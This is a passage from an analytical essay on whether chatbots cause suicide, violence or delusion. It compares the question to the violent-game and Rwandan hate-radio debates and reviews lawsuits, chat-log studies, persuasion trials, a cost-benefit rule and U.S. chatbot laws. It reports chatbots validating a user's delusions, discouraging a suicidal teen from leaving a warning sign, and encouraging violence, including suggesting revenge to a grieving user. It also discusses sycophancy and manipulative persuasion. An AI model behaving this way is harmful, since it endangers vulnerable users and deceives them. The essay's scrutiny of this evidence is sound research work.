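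Both counts could be correct, because a message that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide. As with the noise blasts, the total depends on what people choose to count. One exchange in the complaint is more informative than either total. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the passage is complete, the chatbot discouraged a step that might have saved him. The exchange is directly relevant to what would have happened without the chatbot, although nobody can know whether his family would have seen the sign in time.

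A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. His father says that conversations with ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He also says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The count shows that the conversations dwelt on the subject, but a discussion of Greek ethics would use the same words. The allegation therefore depends on what the chatbot told Mathias about his own life and on whether he or the chatbot first connected flourishing with suffering.

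The clearest case of an attack on someone else involves delusions. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos online of chats in which ChatGPT agreed with his beliefs that people were watching him and that his mother had tried to poison him. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, promised to review the suit and said it was improving ChatGPT's responses to distress.

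The chats Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother. They are strong evidence that ChatGPT validated his delusions, but not that it encouraged him to attack her. The validation might still have been decisive, since a man who believes his mother is poisoning him has a motive he would otherwise lack. To judge whether it was, a court would need to know how firmly he held the belief before ChatGPT agreed with it and whether anyone else was challenging it.

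### Nineteen users who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked by hand every user message it marked as suicidal or violent.

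Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 confirmed messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in another 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, though one passage of the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%. One user, who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

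That reply plainly encourages violence, so it is hard to maintain that chatbots never do. The percentages are much less useful, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. We can therefore infer little from the chatbots' failure rate in this group about their failure rate with other users. A third of 82 messages is also only about 27, and a few people could have written most of them. Anyone who repeats that chatbots encourage violence "in a third of cases" should add that the cases came from 19 people who were chosen because they had been harmed.

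The study also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suspect that such messages keep people talking. But lonely or infatuated people might both write romantic messages and talk for longer, whatever the chatbot replied. The same difficulty arises with teenagers who play violent games and get into fights.

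*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users, can lead even a perfectly rational person into a delusion. The person treats each reply as evidence and becomes more confident, and the chatbot then agrees with the stronger belief. The paper also considers a chatbot that reports only true facts but selects which ones. For example, if seven facts count against a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him and three seem to support it, a chatbot that mentions only the three may make him more certain without ever stating anything false. As with the General Aggression Model, researchers can test this plausible mechanism, but it does not show how often the harm occurs.

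### How many users are in trouble

OpenAI has published the best-known estimates of how often users are in distress. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025), so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

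These are counts of people who told ChatGPT about their troubles, and most may have had the same troubles before they opened it. A crisis line also receives many calls from suicidal people, but the number of calls doesn't show that the line makes people suicidal. To find out whether conversations leave people better off, worse off or unchanged, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who had different conversations or none.

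The counts are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's method finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would report 0.15%, and a third of the people it counted would be false alarms. Adding up weekly figures would also count many people more than once, because someone in crisis one week may still be in crisis the next.

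OpenAI announced at the same time, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had reduced undesirable responses to distressed users by 65% to 80%. That figure measures what the model writes, and we cannot infer that suicides fell by a similar proportion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

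Health records give more direct evidence of harm. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched a large collection of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The true number could be higher, because psychiatrists do not always ask about chatbots, or lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot a great deal without it making the illness worse.

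Few experiments have followed people over time, and their results are mixed. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three. In another experiment, with 3,000 people, those who used an uncritically affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives. Neither result concerns violence or suicide. JCOTS concludes that there is little evidence that chatbots' design generally causes emotional harm across the population, but it considers the individual cases serious enough to justify new laws.

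### Reasoning from a single case

After a school shooting, journalists often report that the killer played violent video games. This is weak evidence that games contributed, because so many boys who never shoot anyone play them too. The same problem arises when investigators find a chatbot on the phone of a teenager who has died by suicide.

JCOTS cites a 2025 survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide and suicidal teenagers used them as often as others did, about 64% of teenagers who died by suicide would have been users. If using a chatbot doubled the risk, the share would be 78%. Finding that a teenager who died by suicide had used a chatbot is therefore almost no evidence that chatbots raise the risk, since it would be likely in either case. Even 20 deaths would include about 13 users if there were no effect and about 16 if the risk doubled,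 a difference that chance could easily produce.

When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide on a day they talked to it, purely by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Users differ from the world population in age and nationality, so the real figure may be quite different, but it must be in the thousands.

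By the same arithmetic, the small number of lawsuits should not reassure anyone. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. Either effect would be compatible with 33 lawsuits, because families rarely sue over an influence they cannot see, and prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits.

A chat log is still much better evidence about its own case than a game found in a killer's bedroom. Millions of people play the same game, and finding it there does not show how the killer responded to it. A log records what the chatbot wrote to one person, in what order, and how that person replied. Suppose one man tells a chatbot on the first evening that he will attack his brother on Sunday, and it answers that it understands his anger. Another man asks for help with a budget, and over two months the chatbot keeps suggesting that his brother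 has cheated him. He objects at first, then adopts the chatbot's phrases and repeats them in a note he writes before attacking his brother. The second log is far stronger evidence of influence, because the man's intention appears after the chatbot's suggestions and he expresses it in the chatbot's phrases.

Even the second log cannot rule out other causes, because it doesn't show what his wife told him, whether he had stopped taking medication or what his brother did that week. Lawyers may also quote only the passages that help their side, so a fair judgement requires the whole log. If the chatbot explained how to carry out the attack, the log may show that he followed its instructions, but giving him instructions is a separate route to harm from giving him a reason to attack.

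A single case with strong evidence that a model's response led to harm may show a developer exactly which response to fix, but it cannot establish how often such harm occurs. A doctor who sees a patient go into shock minutes after an injection may be right that the drug caused it, but cannot tell from that case whether this happens to one patient in 100 or one in a million. To estimate the rate, the doctor needs to know how many people received the drug and how many of them went into shock.

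### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Researchers have occasionally measured incitement across a whole population. The best-known example is David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), a study of the radio station RTLM, which urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not have isolated the station's influence, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in.

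Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared Rwandan villages where hills blocked the radio signal with similar villages nearby that received it clearly. He measured participation in the violence by how many people local courts later prosecuted for it, and adjusted for features such as altitude and distance from the transmitter. Villages with better reception had more participants. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Much of the effect on militia violence spread between neighbouring villages, as people who had heard the station drew in others who had not.

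Research on violent games and chatbots lacks this kind of evidence. The outcome was participation in a genocide rather than a noise blast or a questionnaire answer, and exposure depended partly on whether hills happened to block the radio signal. The estimate still depends on the assumption that the hills affected violence mainly through radio reception. If they also made it harder for militias to reach a village or easier for victims to hide, some of the apparent effect of the broadcasts would be due to terrain. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of perpetrators, because courts depended on surviving witnesses.

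The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the popular belief that radio was a main cause of the genocide. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he argued that the reach of the broadcasts and the timing of the violence did not fit that belief, and that perpetrators described being recruited face to face. His argument is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which leaves about 90% of participation to other causes. In a 2018 critique that addresses Yanagizawa-Drott's study more directly, Gordon Danning argued that researchers need evidence about who listened before they draw conclusions from where people could receive a signal.

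We cannot infer from this finding how dangerous a chatbot is. RTLM deliberately called for killing in a country where the government and armed militias were organizing it, and listeners knew their neighbours could hear the same message. A chatbot talks to one person in private and can tailor its answers to that person, and its developer has usually instructed it to discourage violence.

The method could still work for AI models. Developers often release a new version of a model to some users before others. If developers chose the first group at random, researchers could compare deaths or hospital admissions in the two groups, with users' consent and strict protection of their records. But at a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, a one-month study would need about 220 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the versions. Only a few developers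 have that many users, and outside researchers could not run the study without their help. Hospital admissions for self-harm are more common than suicides, so a study of them would need fewer people, but it would not directly measure the deaths that the lawsuits are about.

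## Personalized outputs and effects that differ between users

Comparing two versions of a model estimates the average effect over everyone who used them. Few of those users may have experienced an effect close to that average, because each had a different conversation. Two people who use the same chatbot may not read a single sentence in common, whereas two people who play the same shooting game meet the same premade enemies and levels in a slightly different order.

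### Why a conversation differs from a game

The woman with a grudge against her former colleague influences what the chatbot writes to her. A bitter message gets a different reply from a calm one, and if the reply suggests that she may be partly to blame, she can object, rephrase the question or start again until she gets one that agrees with her. She asks about the colleague on bad evenings rather than good ones, so she reads most of what the chatbot writes about him when she is angriest.

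Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, but they cannot assign the conversations people have with it. If users who received approving replies later behave more violently than other users, the replies may have influenced them, or angrier users may have prompted more approving replies.

Social media has the same problem in a milder form. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) assessed depression in 479 adolescents and then asked about their social media use every day for 100 days. Depressed adolescents scrolled for as long and posted as often as the others but reported feeling twice as insecure. A researcher who recorded only screen time would have missed this difference.

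### Three kinds of personalization

People use "personalization" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.

| Kind | What the model uses | What it might do with the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Known traits | Facts it has before the conversation, such as age, job or politics | Appeal to the loyalty that nurses expect of each other |
| Adaptation within a conversation | What she has written so far | Drop an argument she rejected and return to one she liked |
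| Memory across conversations | Notes on earlier conversations | Mention what the colleague did to her in March |

Researchers can separate these effects by varying them independently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment on sycophancy that gives a model the same 3,298 test prompts under 13 conditions. Some conditions include a user profile but no earlier conversation, while others include a long conversation with a certain kind of person but no profile. A technical conversation of the same length shows whether length alone changes the answers, and a mismatched profile shows whether the profile's details matter. This design measures only what the model writes, so measuring how its answers affect people would require human participants.

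### Who is susceptible

Media researchers have long suspected that small average effects hide large differences between people. *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2013) names three sources of these differences. Dispositional susceptibility comes from a person's temperament, attitudes and moods, developmental susceptibility from their stage of development, and social susceptibility from their family, friends and culture. For example, violent media may more strongly affect a child whose family accepts physical violence.

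In their model, each of these factors influences what people choose to watch and also strengthens or weakens their response to it. An aggressive teenager is more likely to choose a violent film and may also react to it more strongly. The film may then make him more aggressive, which leads him to choose more such films. Valkenburg and Peter see strong evidence that dispositions influence what people choose, and weaker evidence that they change how people respond.

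They also propose that content has more effect when it fits what a person already believes and feels, partly because familiar ideas take less effort to absorb. If so, a sycophantic chatbot is a particular concern because it produces content that suits each user, whereas a teenager has to look for a film that suits his mood.

To test whether effects differ between people, researchers began estimating them for each person separately. *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers, 2024) describes a study that sent 387 adolescents 126 short surveys each over three weeks. The average effect of browsing social media on well-being was zero, but the estimated effect was at least slightly negative (-.05 or lower) for 20% of the adolescents and at least slightly positive for another 20%. Few of the individual estimates were statistically significant.

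Much of that spread could be noise. Participants completed about 97 surveys on average, and a correlation based on 97 answers has a standard error of about .10. Even if browsing affected nobody, simple correlations calculated for each person would fall below -.05 for about 31% of people and above .05 for another 31%. Valkenburg's team used a statistical method that reduces this noise by pulling unreliable estimates towards the average, but counting the people on each side of a cut-off still treats each person's uncertain estimate as exact.

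Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, object that almost any psychological study will find some variation, so finding it shows little. They want researchers to test whether the variation is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter. They also point out that researchers turned to individual differences after average effects came out near zero and the public remained worried. Valkenburg and colleagues reply that their method can distinguish real variation from noise, and that they set their smallest effect of interest in advance.

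A better test is whether the same people are susceptible twice. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, repeated the three weeks of surveys with 297 of the adolescents six months later. An adolescent's general well-being was quite stable, with a correlation of .73 between the two periods, but the effect of social media on it was not, with a correlation of .11. Social media had a negative effect on only 3% of them both times.

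That is about what we would expect if the two lists of harmed adolescents were unrelated. Assuming a bell curve, the averages and spreads that Pouwels and colleagues report imply that about 28% would count as harmed in the first period and 12% in the second. Multiplying these shares gives the overlap expected by chance, 3.4%. A Covid lockdown fell between the two periods, so real changes in the adolescents' lives may explain some of the instability. Either way, a developer who identified vulnerable users this year could not assume that the same people would be vulnerable next year.

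Results also depend on what researchers count as exposure. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026) analyses 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents and reports consistently negative effects on mental health for 60% of them, far more than in the earlier research. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. The adolescents in Pouwels's study reported on only Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp, which may partly explain the difference.

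### Finding subgroups by searching for them

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on aggression, and a researcher tests it separately in 20 unrelated subgroups, such as anxious men or lonely students. There is a 64% chance that at least one subgroup will show a statistically significant effect. If it is lonely students, the researcher can then write a paper with a plausible explanation of why they are vulnerable. To guard against this, researchers should name the subgroup in advance or confirm the finding in new people.

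Failing to find differences between subgroups is weak evidence that an effect is the same for everyone. If researchers split a sample in half, the estimated difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. They therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect, and 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size. It is unsurprising that the Active Site trial found no subgroup differences, since only nine people completed its core tasks.

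### Trials of personalized persuasion

The best-known trial of personalized persuasion seemed to find a large effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

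GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with human opponents who had no such information. In a simpler analysis, the difference in agreement was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, which was not statistically significant.

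Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the effect of personalization. The original paper reported a significant difference because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from -2.9% to 127.6%, so personalization may have helped a great deal or not at all. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still gave 81.2% as the effect of personalization and described a consensus that it is decisive.

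A far larger set of experiments found that it added little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three ways of tailoring the arguments:

- telling the model what the participant thought about the issue and why
- training it on conversations labelled with participants' opinions and personal details
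- using a second model, trained on such information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant

Together, these methods moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the total effect to 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. This instruction also made the model's claims less accurate.

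This is strong evidence that knowing a person's traits and opinions adds little to political persuasion, but it doesn't show that adapting to what a person writes adds little, because the models in the untailored conversations still read and answered everything participants wrote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include many more facts than a short message, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

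Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts had advised. A chatbot then argued against the experts. It was less persuasive when it explained its points through the participant's job or hobbies. When it did this and was also warm and full of praise, it did only as well as the plain version.

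In that experiment, the chatbot said it was using the participant's background, which may have put people off. Most participants who had first approved the money still changed their minds, whichever version they talked to. Evidently, a chatbot can be persuasive enough to cause concern even without tailoring.

Memory has had less testing. In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but neither kind of personalization made a significant difference to this. Nor did either kind make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test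 of over-reliance.

Both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first day. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember that day, so the difference must have come from its instructions to personalize or from chance. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster when their chatbot had a memory, although they did not report this. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned that analysis and tested many outcomes, so it needs repeating. They designed the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

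### From opinions to harmful acts

Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act, but models can do both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. The participants were paid survey-takers, and other people might be harder to engage. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity. Researchers therefore can't assume that whatever changes people's feelings about a chatbot will also change their behaviour.

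These trials make it less plausible that a model could control almost anyone whose personal data it has, as many people fear. Like the earlier manipulation experiments, they provide much less evidence about violence or suicide, because the participants were mostly ordinary adults who discussed assigned topics for a few hours at most.

The averages also don't show how the effect was distributed. Tailoring might have moved everyone in Hackenburg's experiments by 0.43 points, or one person in 100 by 43 points and nobody else. The average would be the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of serious assaults.

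### Correcting one person's mistakes

With practical help, personalization has a more obvious use, because a chatbot can respond to the mistake a person has just made.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right. About 11% of beginners will complete it. A manual that makes any two steps foolproof raises this to 17%. A chatbot that catches half of each beginner's mistakes, wherever they occur, raises it to 35%. The chatbot's advantage comes from helping each person where they need it, and it grows with the number of steps.

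That calculation assumes the chatbot never makes things worse. If it also spoils one in ten of the steps the beginner did correctly, only 14% will finish, fewer than with the manual. The beginner must also notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately. The man who wants his neighbours' passwords can paste in an error message, but a novice in a laboratory may not realize the cells are dying.

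The uplift trials cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because any measured benefit could have come from better explanations or from individual correction. Researchers could separate the two by giving a third group a fixed manual written by the same model. They could also give each member of that group a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain as much advice but respond to another person's mistakes. If people with their own conversations did much better, the ability to ask follow-up questions would deserve more attention from testers than the quality of a single answer.

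### No harm among 10,000 users

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 users of a chatbot and none comes to serious harm. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of no cases among 10,000 users, so 3 in 10,000 is the upper 95% bound. At that rate, 300,000 out of a billion users would be harmed.

The true number of people harmed may be zero, but a study of 10,000 people is too small to rule out 300,000. To bring the upper bound on the rate of harm down to one in a million, researchers would need to follow about three million people without seeing a case. Even then, the bound would apply only to users like those in the study. If the researchers excluded people with a history of psychosis, as a cautious ethics board might require, they may have excluded nearly everyone at risk.

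If the harm is concentrated in a small group of users, a small study of that group can detect it as well as a large study of the general population. Suppose that 1% of users are susceptible and the chatbot harms 3% of those, which again makes 3 in 10,000 overall. A study of 100 susceptible people would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the same as a study of 10,000 people from the general population. But researchers would have to know whom to recruit, and Pouwels's results suggest that susceptibility may be hard to predict.

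Most of these harms also happen to people who never use a chatbot, so researchers need a comparison as well as a count of cases.

### Studies that could detect uneven effects

A case-control study starts with people who have come to harm. Researchers might take patients admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis, find similar people who were not admitted, and compare how both groups had used chatbots. Suppose 20% of people are heavy users and heavy use doubles the risk. About a third of the patients would then be heavy users, and a study of 170 patients and 170 others would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 3 in 10,000 people were admitted each year, researchers who instead followed a random sample for a year would need about 350,000 people for the same chance.

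The design can mislead because, as with the psychiatric case notes, illness may come before heavy use. Patients' families also have more reason than other families to search old chats for an explanation. Researchers can reduce both problems by using the developer's records instead of people's memories and counting only use from before the first symptoms. However, the date of the first symptoms is often uncertain. The result is a ratio, so researchers still need hospital statistics to estimate how many people were harmed.

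Researchers could learn more by linking chat logs to health records. Logs show what the model wrote and when, which a survey cannot recover. With users' consent, a trusted body could match the logs to the records and release only totals, so that neither the developer nor the researchers would see who had been ill.

Correlations in chat logs can be badly misleading. Chatbots recommend crisis lines mostly to suicidal people, so users who receive that advice will attempt suicide more often than other users even if the advice saves lives. The logs also omit conversations with other companies' chatbots. People who agree to share their records may also differ from those who refuse; for example, someone with delusions about surveillance would be especially likely to refuse.

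The randomly staggered releases described in the previous section avoid much of this confusion, and developers could use them for a single feature such as memory. But developers may instead release a feature first to paying customers or users in one country, who differ from other users in more ways than having the feature.

Even a random release has limits, which *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains for social media. People influence each other, so a feature may affect someone who doesn't have it through friends who do. In one Facebook experiment, a message about voting produced 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Withdrawing a feature may also fail to undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to stopping language lessons for a week, which would hardly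 reduce anyone's fluency. In an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), switching to the recommendation algorithm affected people who had not used it before, but switching it off had no effect on people who had.

An outage like the one imagined earlier is therefore a better test of immediate practical help than of beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced for months. A thief who needs the model that day has to stop, but a man who has come to believe through his chats that his brother is cheating him will go on believing it.

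Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that experiments on social media usually underestimate its effects on society. The warning is reasonable, but it could become another way to explain away every null result, as happened with violent games. They argue more persuasively that researchers should combine methods with different weaknesses. If a case-control study found twice the risk among people whose chatbots had a memory, early illness might explain that result, but it could not explain why admissions also rose in a randomly chosen group that received the feature three months before everyone else.

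## How much evidence should be required before acting

Studies that link chat logs to health records take years to organise, so developers and legislators have to decide what to do in the meantime. In the dispute over violent games, people often confused the question of whether games cause violence with the question of whether a particular measure, such as an age label or a ban on sales, is justified. Supporters of a ban tended to insist that the science was settled, while opponents tended to insist that it showed nothing. But a parent can sensibly keep a gory game from a six-year-old without proof that it would do any harm, and a legislature could be certain that games cause slightly more shoving and still have no good reason to ban them.

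### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A simple rule keeps the two questions apart. A measure is worth taking if:

**Probability that the harm is real × loss the measure would avert if it is > cost of the measure**

The loss averted is only the harm that this measure would prevent, which is usually much less than the total harm. Whatever the measure takes away from people who would have come to no harm counts against it.

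Suppose, using invented figures, that critics allege a chatbot encourages violence and, if they are right, it does $100 million of damage a year. The developer could add a safeguard that makes the chatbot object when a user announces a plan to hurt someone. This would prevent 30% of the damage and cost $1.5 million a year, partly because it would annoy novelists by objecting to characters who plan murders. Banning the chatbot would prevent 90% of the damage and cost $60 million a year, mostly because millions of people would lose a service they value.

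| Measure | Loss averted if the allegation is true | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard instead of nothing | $30 million | $1.5 million | 5% |
| Ban instead of nothing | $90 million | $60 million | 67% |
| Ban instead of the safeguard | $60 million more | $58.5 million more | 97.5% |

Someone who thinks the allegation is 20% likely to be true should support the safeguard and oppose the ban, and can still say openly that the allegation is probably false.

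At a probability of 70%, the ban would avert an expected $63 million in harm at a cost of $60 million, so it satisfies the rule. But the safeguard would avert an expected $21 million for only $1.5 million, which is much better value. Campaigners who compare a ban only with doing nothing therefore make the ban look far easier to justify than it is.

The evidence required also depends on how easily a measure can be undone. If a year-long trial finds that the safeguard is useless, the developer can remove it and has lost $1.5 million. At a probability of 20%, waiting a year for the trial before adding it would mean $6 million in expected damage, so the developer should add the safeguard and study it at the same time. A ban is harder to undo, since the company may have closed by the time the evidence arrives. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers,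 is impossible to undo, so the risk of a permanent mistake is a reason to delay the release.

The rule is easy to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would justify spending $1 million, and it is easy to invent a scenario that is at least that likely. People who propose a measure for this reason should at least describe each step that leads to the harm and offer evidence for the most doubtful one. They should also consider equally unlikely harms from the measure, such as a vaccine being delayed because a filter blocked a biologist's questions.

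Another objection is that the rule treats freedom of speech as one more cost to weigh. American courts reject that approach.

### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

In 2005 California banned selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" and had no serious value for minors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by a vote of 7 to 2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

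Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that video games are speech, like books and films. A year earlier the Court had rejected as "startling and dangerous" the idea that a government may punish a category of speech whenever its social costs outweigh its value. California's law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions on the content of speech survive. The state had to identify an actual problem, show a compelling interest in solving it, and show that restricting speech was necessary.

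California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from conflicting studies. The Court replied that California bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". According to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, the Court had never before used the phrase "direct causal link" in a free speech case.

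California relied mainly on research by Craig Anderson and a few other psychologists. Scalia objected that nearly all of it was correlational and that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises in the minutes after a game. In one study, children were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore" after playing a violent game. Anderson had also testified that violent games had about the same effect as violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made the Court doubt that it was really trying to prevent aggression.

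The complaint about correlation was partly mistaken, because the finding about louder noises came from experiments, and random assignment can establish that a game caused them. The more serious problem for California was that the experiments could not show that a louder noise was a valid proxy for assault.

The law was also poorly suited to its purposes. A parent, aunt or uncle could still give a child any game, even one California believed was very harmful. Parents who wanted to keep violent games from their children could already rely on the industry's age ratings, which most shops enforced.

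Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, also applied a strict test but weighed the harm to speech against the benefits of the law. He thought the restriction was modest, because adults could buy any game and children could play one with a parent's help. To support the law, he cited longitudinal studies, experiments, brain scans, the 2010 meta-analysis and the statements of medical and psychological associations. He listed studies on both sides in appendices and admitted that, like most judges, he lacked the expertise to say who was right, so he would have deferred to the legislature.

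Breyer had less faith in the age ratings. In 2004, federal investigators found that nearly 70% of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. By 2009 about 20% of those under 17 still could, and nearly half could at one large chain. He also found it odd that, under the ruling, a state could forbid a shop to sell a 13-year-old a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player tortures and kills one.

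Scalia answered that if Breyer could not say whether the studies were right, California had not proved its case. They disagreed mainly about who should lose when the science is unclear. Breyer's approach is close to the rule above, since he accepted weaker evidence for a restriction he thought imposed only a small burden. But he trusted the professional associations more than they deserved. The APA's 2005 resolution, which he quoted, based its comparison of games with television on learning theory.

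Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have set too high a standard for social science. Hardly any claim about media and serious violence could meet it, because nobody can run a randomized trial to test whether media cause murder. But under a low standard, a government could justify suppressing almost any unpopular material with a few small experiments.

The ruling left open whether violent games are harmful. Scalia wrote that perhaps they do present a problem, but that the government cannot address many problems by restricting speech.

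### The chatbot laws of 2026

American states are now regulating chatbots, also on uncertain evidence. JCOTS reports that 34 states considered about 100 bills in 2026 and that 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, while *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (2026) counts 12. Most of the laws require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, a procedure for users who mention suicide, safety reports, and stricter protection for minors.

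Some states have gone further. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed laws in September that include limits on chatbot sessions. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes a bill that New York's legislature passed in June. The bill would ban companies from offering companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

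The reasoning in *Brown* applies most directly to bans like New York's. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that such bans restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. The bans may also cover too little, as California's law did when it left out violent cartoons. JCOTS found no meaningful policy difference between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use for company. In a survey it cites, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and only 9% used Character.AI, a companion service. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that worry its supporters.

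Developers can argue that parental controls make a ban unnecessary, just as game companies argued that age ratings did. That argument is currently weaker for chatbots. Federal investigators had tested how often shops sold restricted games to children, but JCOTS found little public information about how well chatbot companies' safeguards work.

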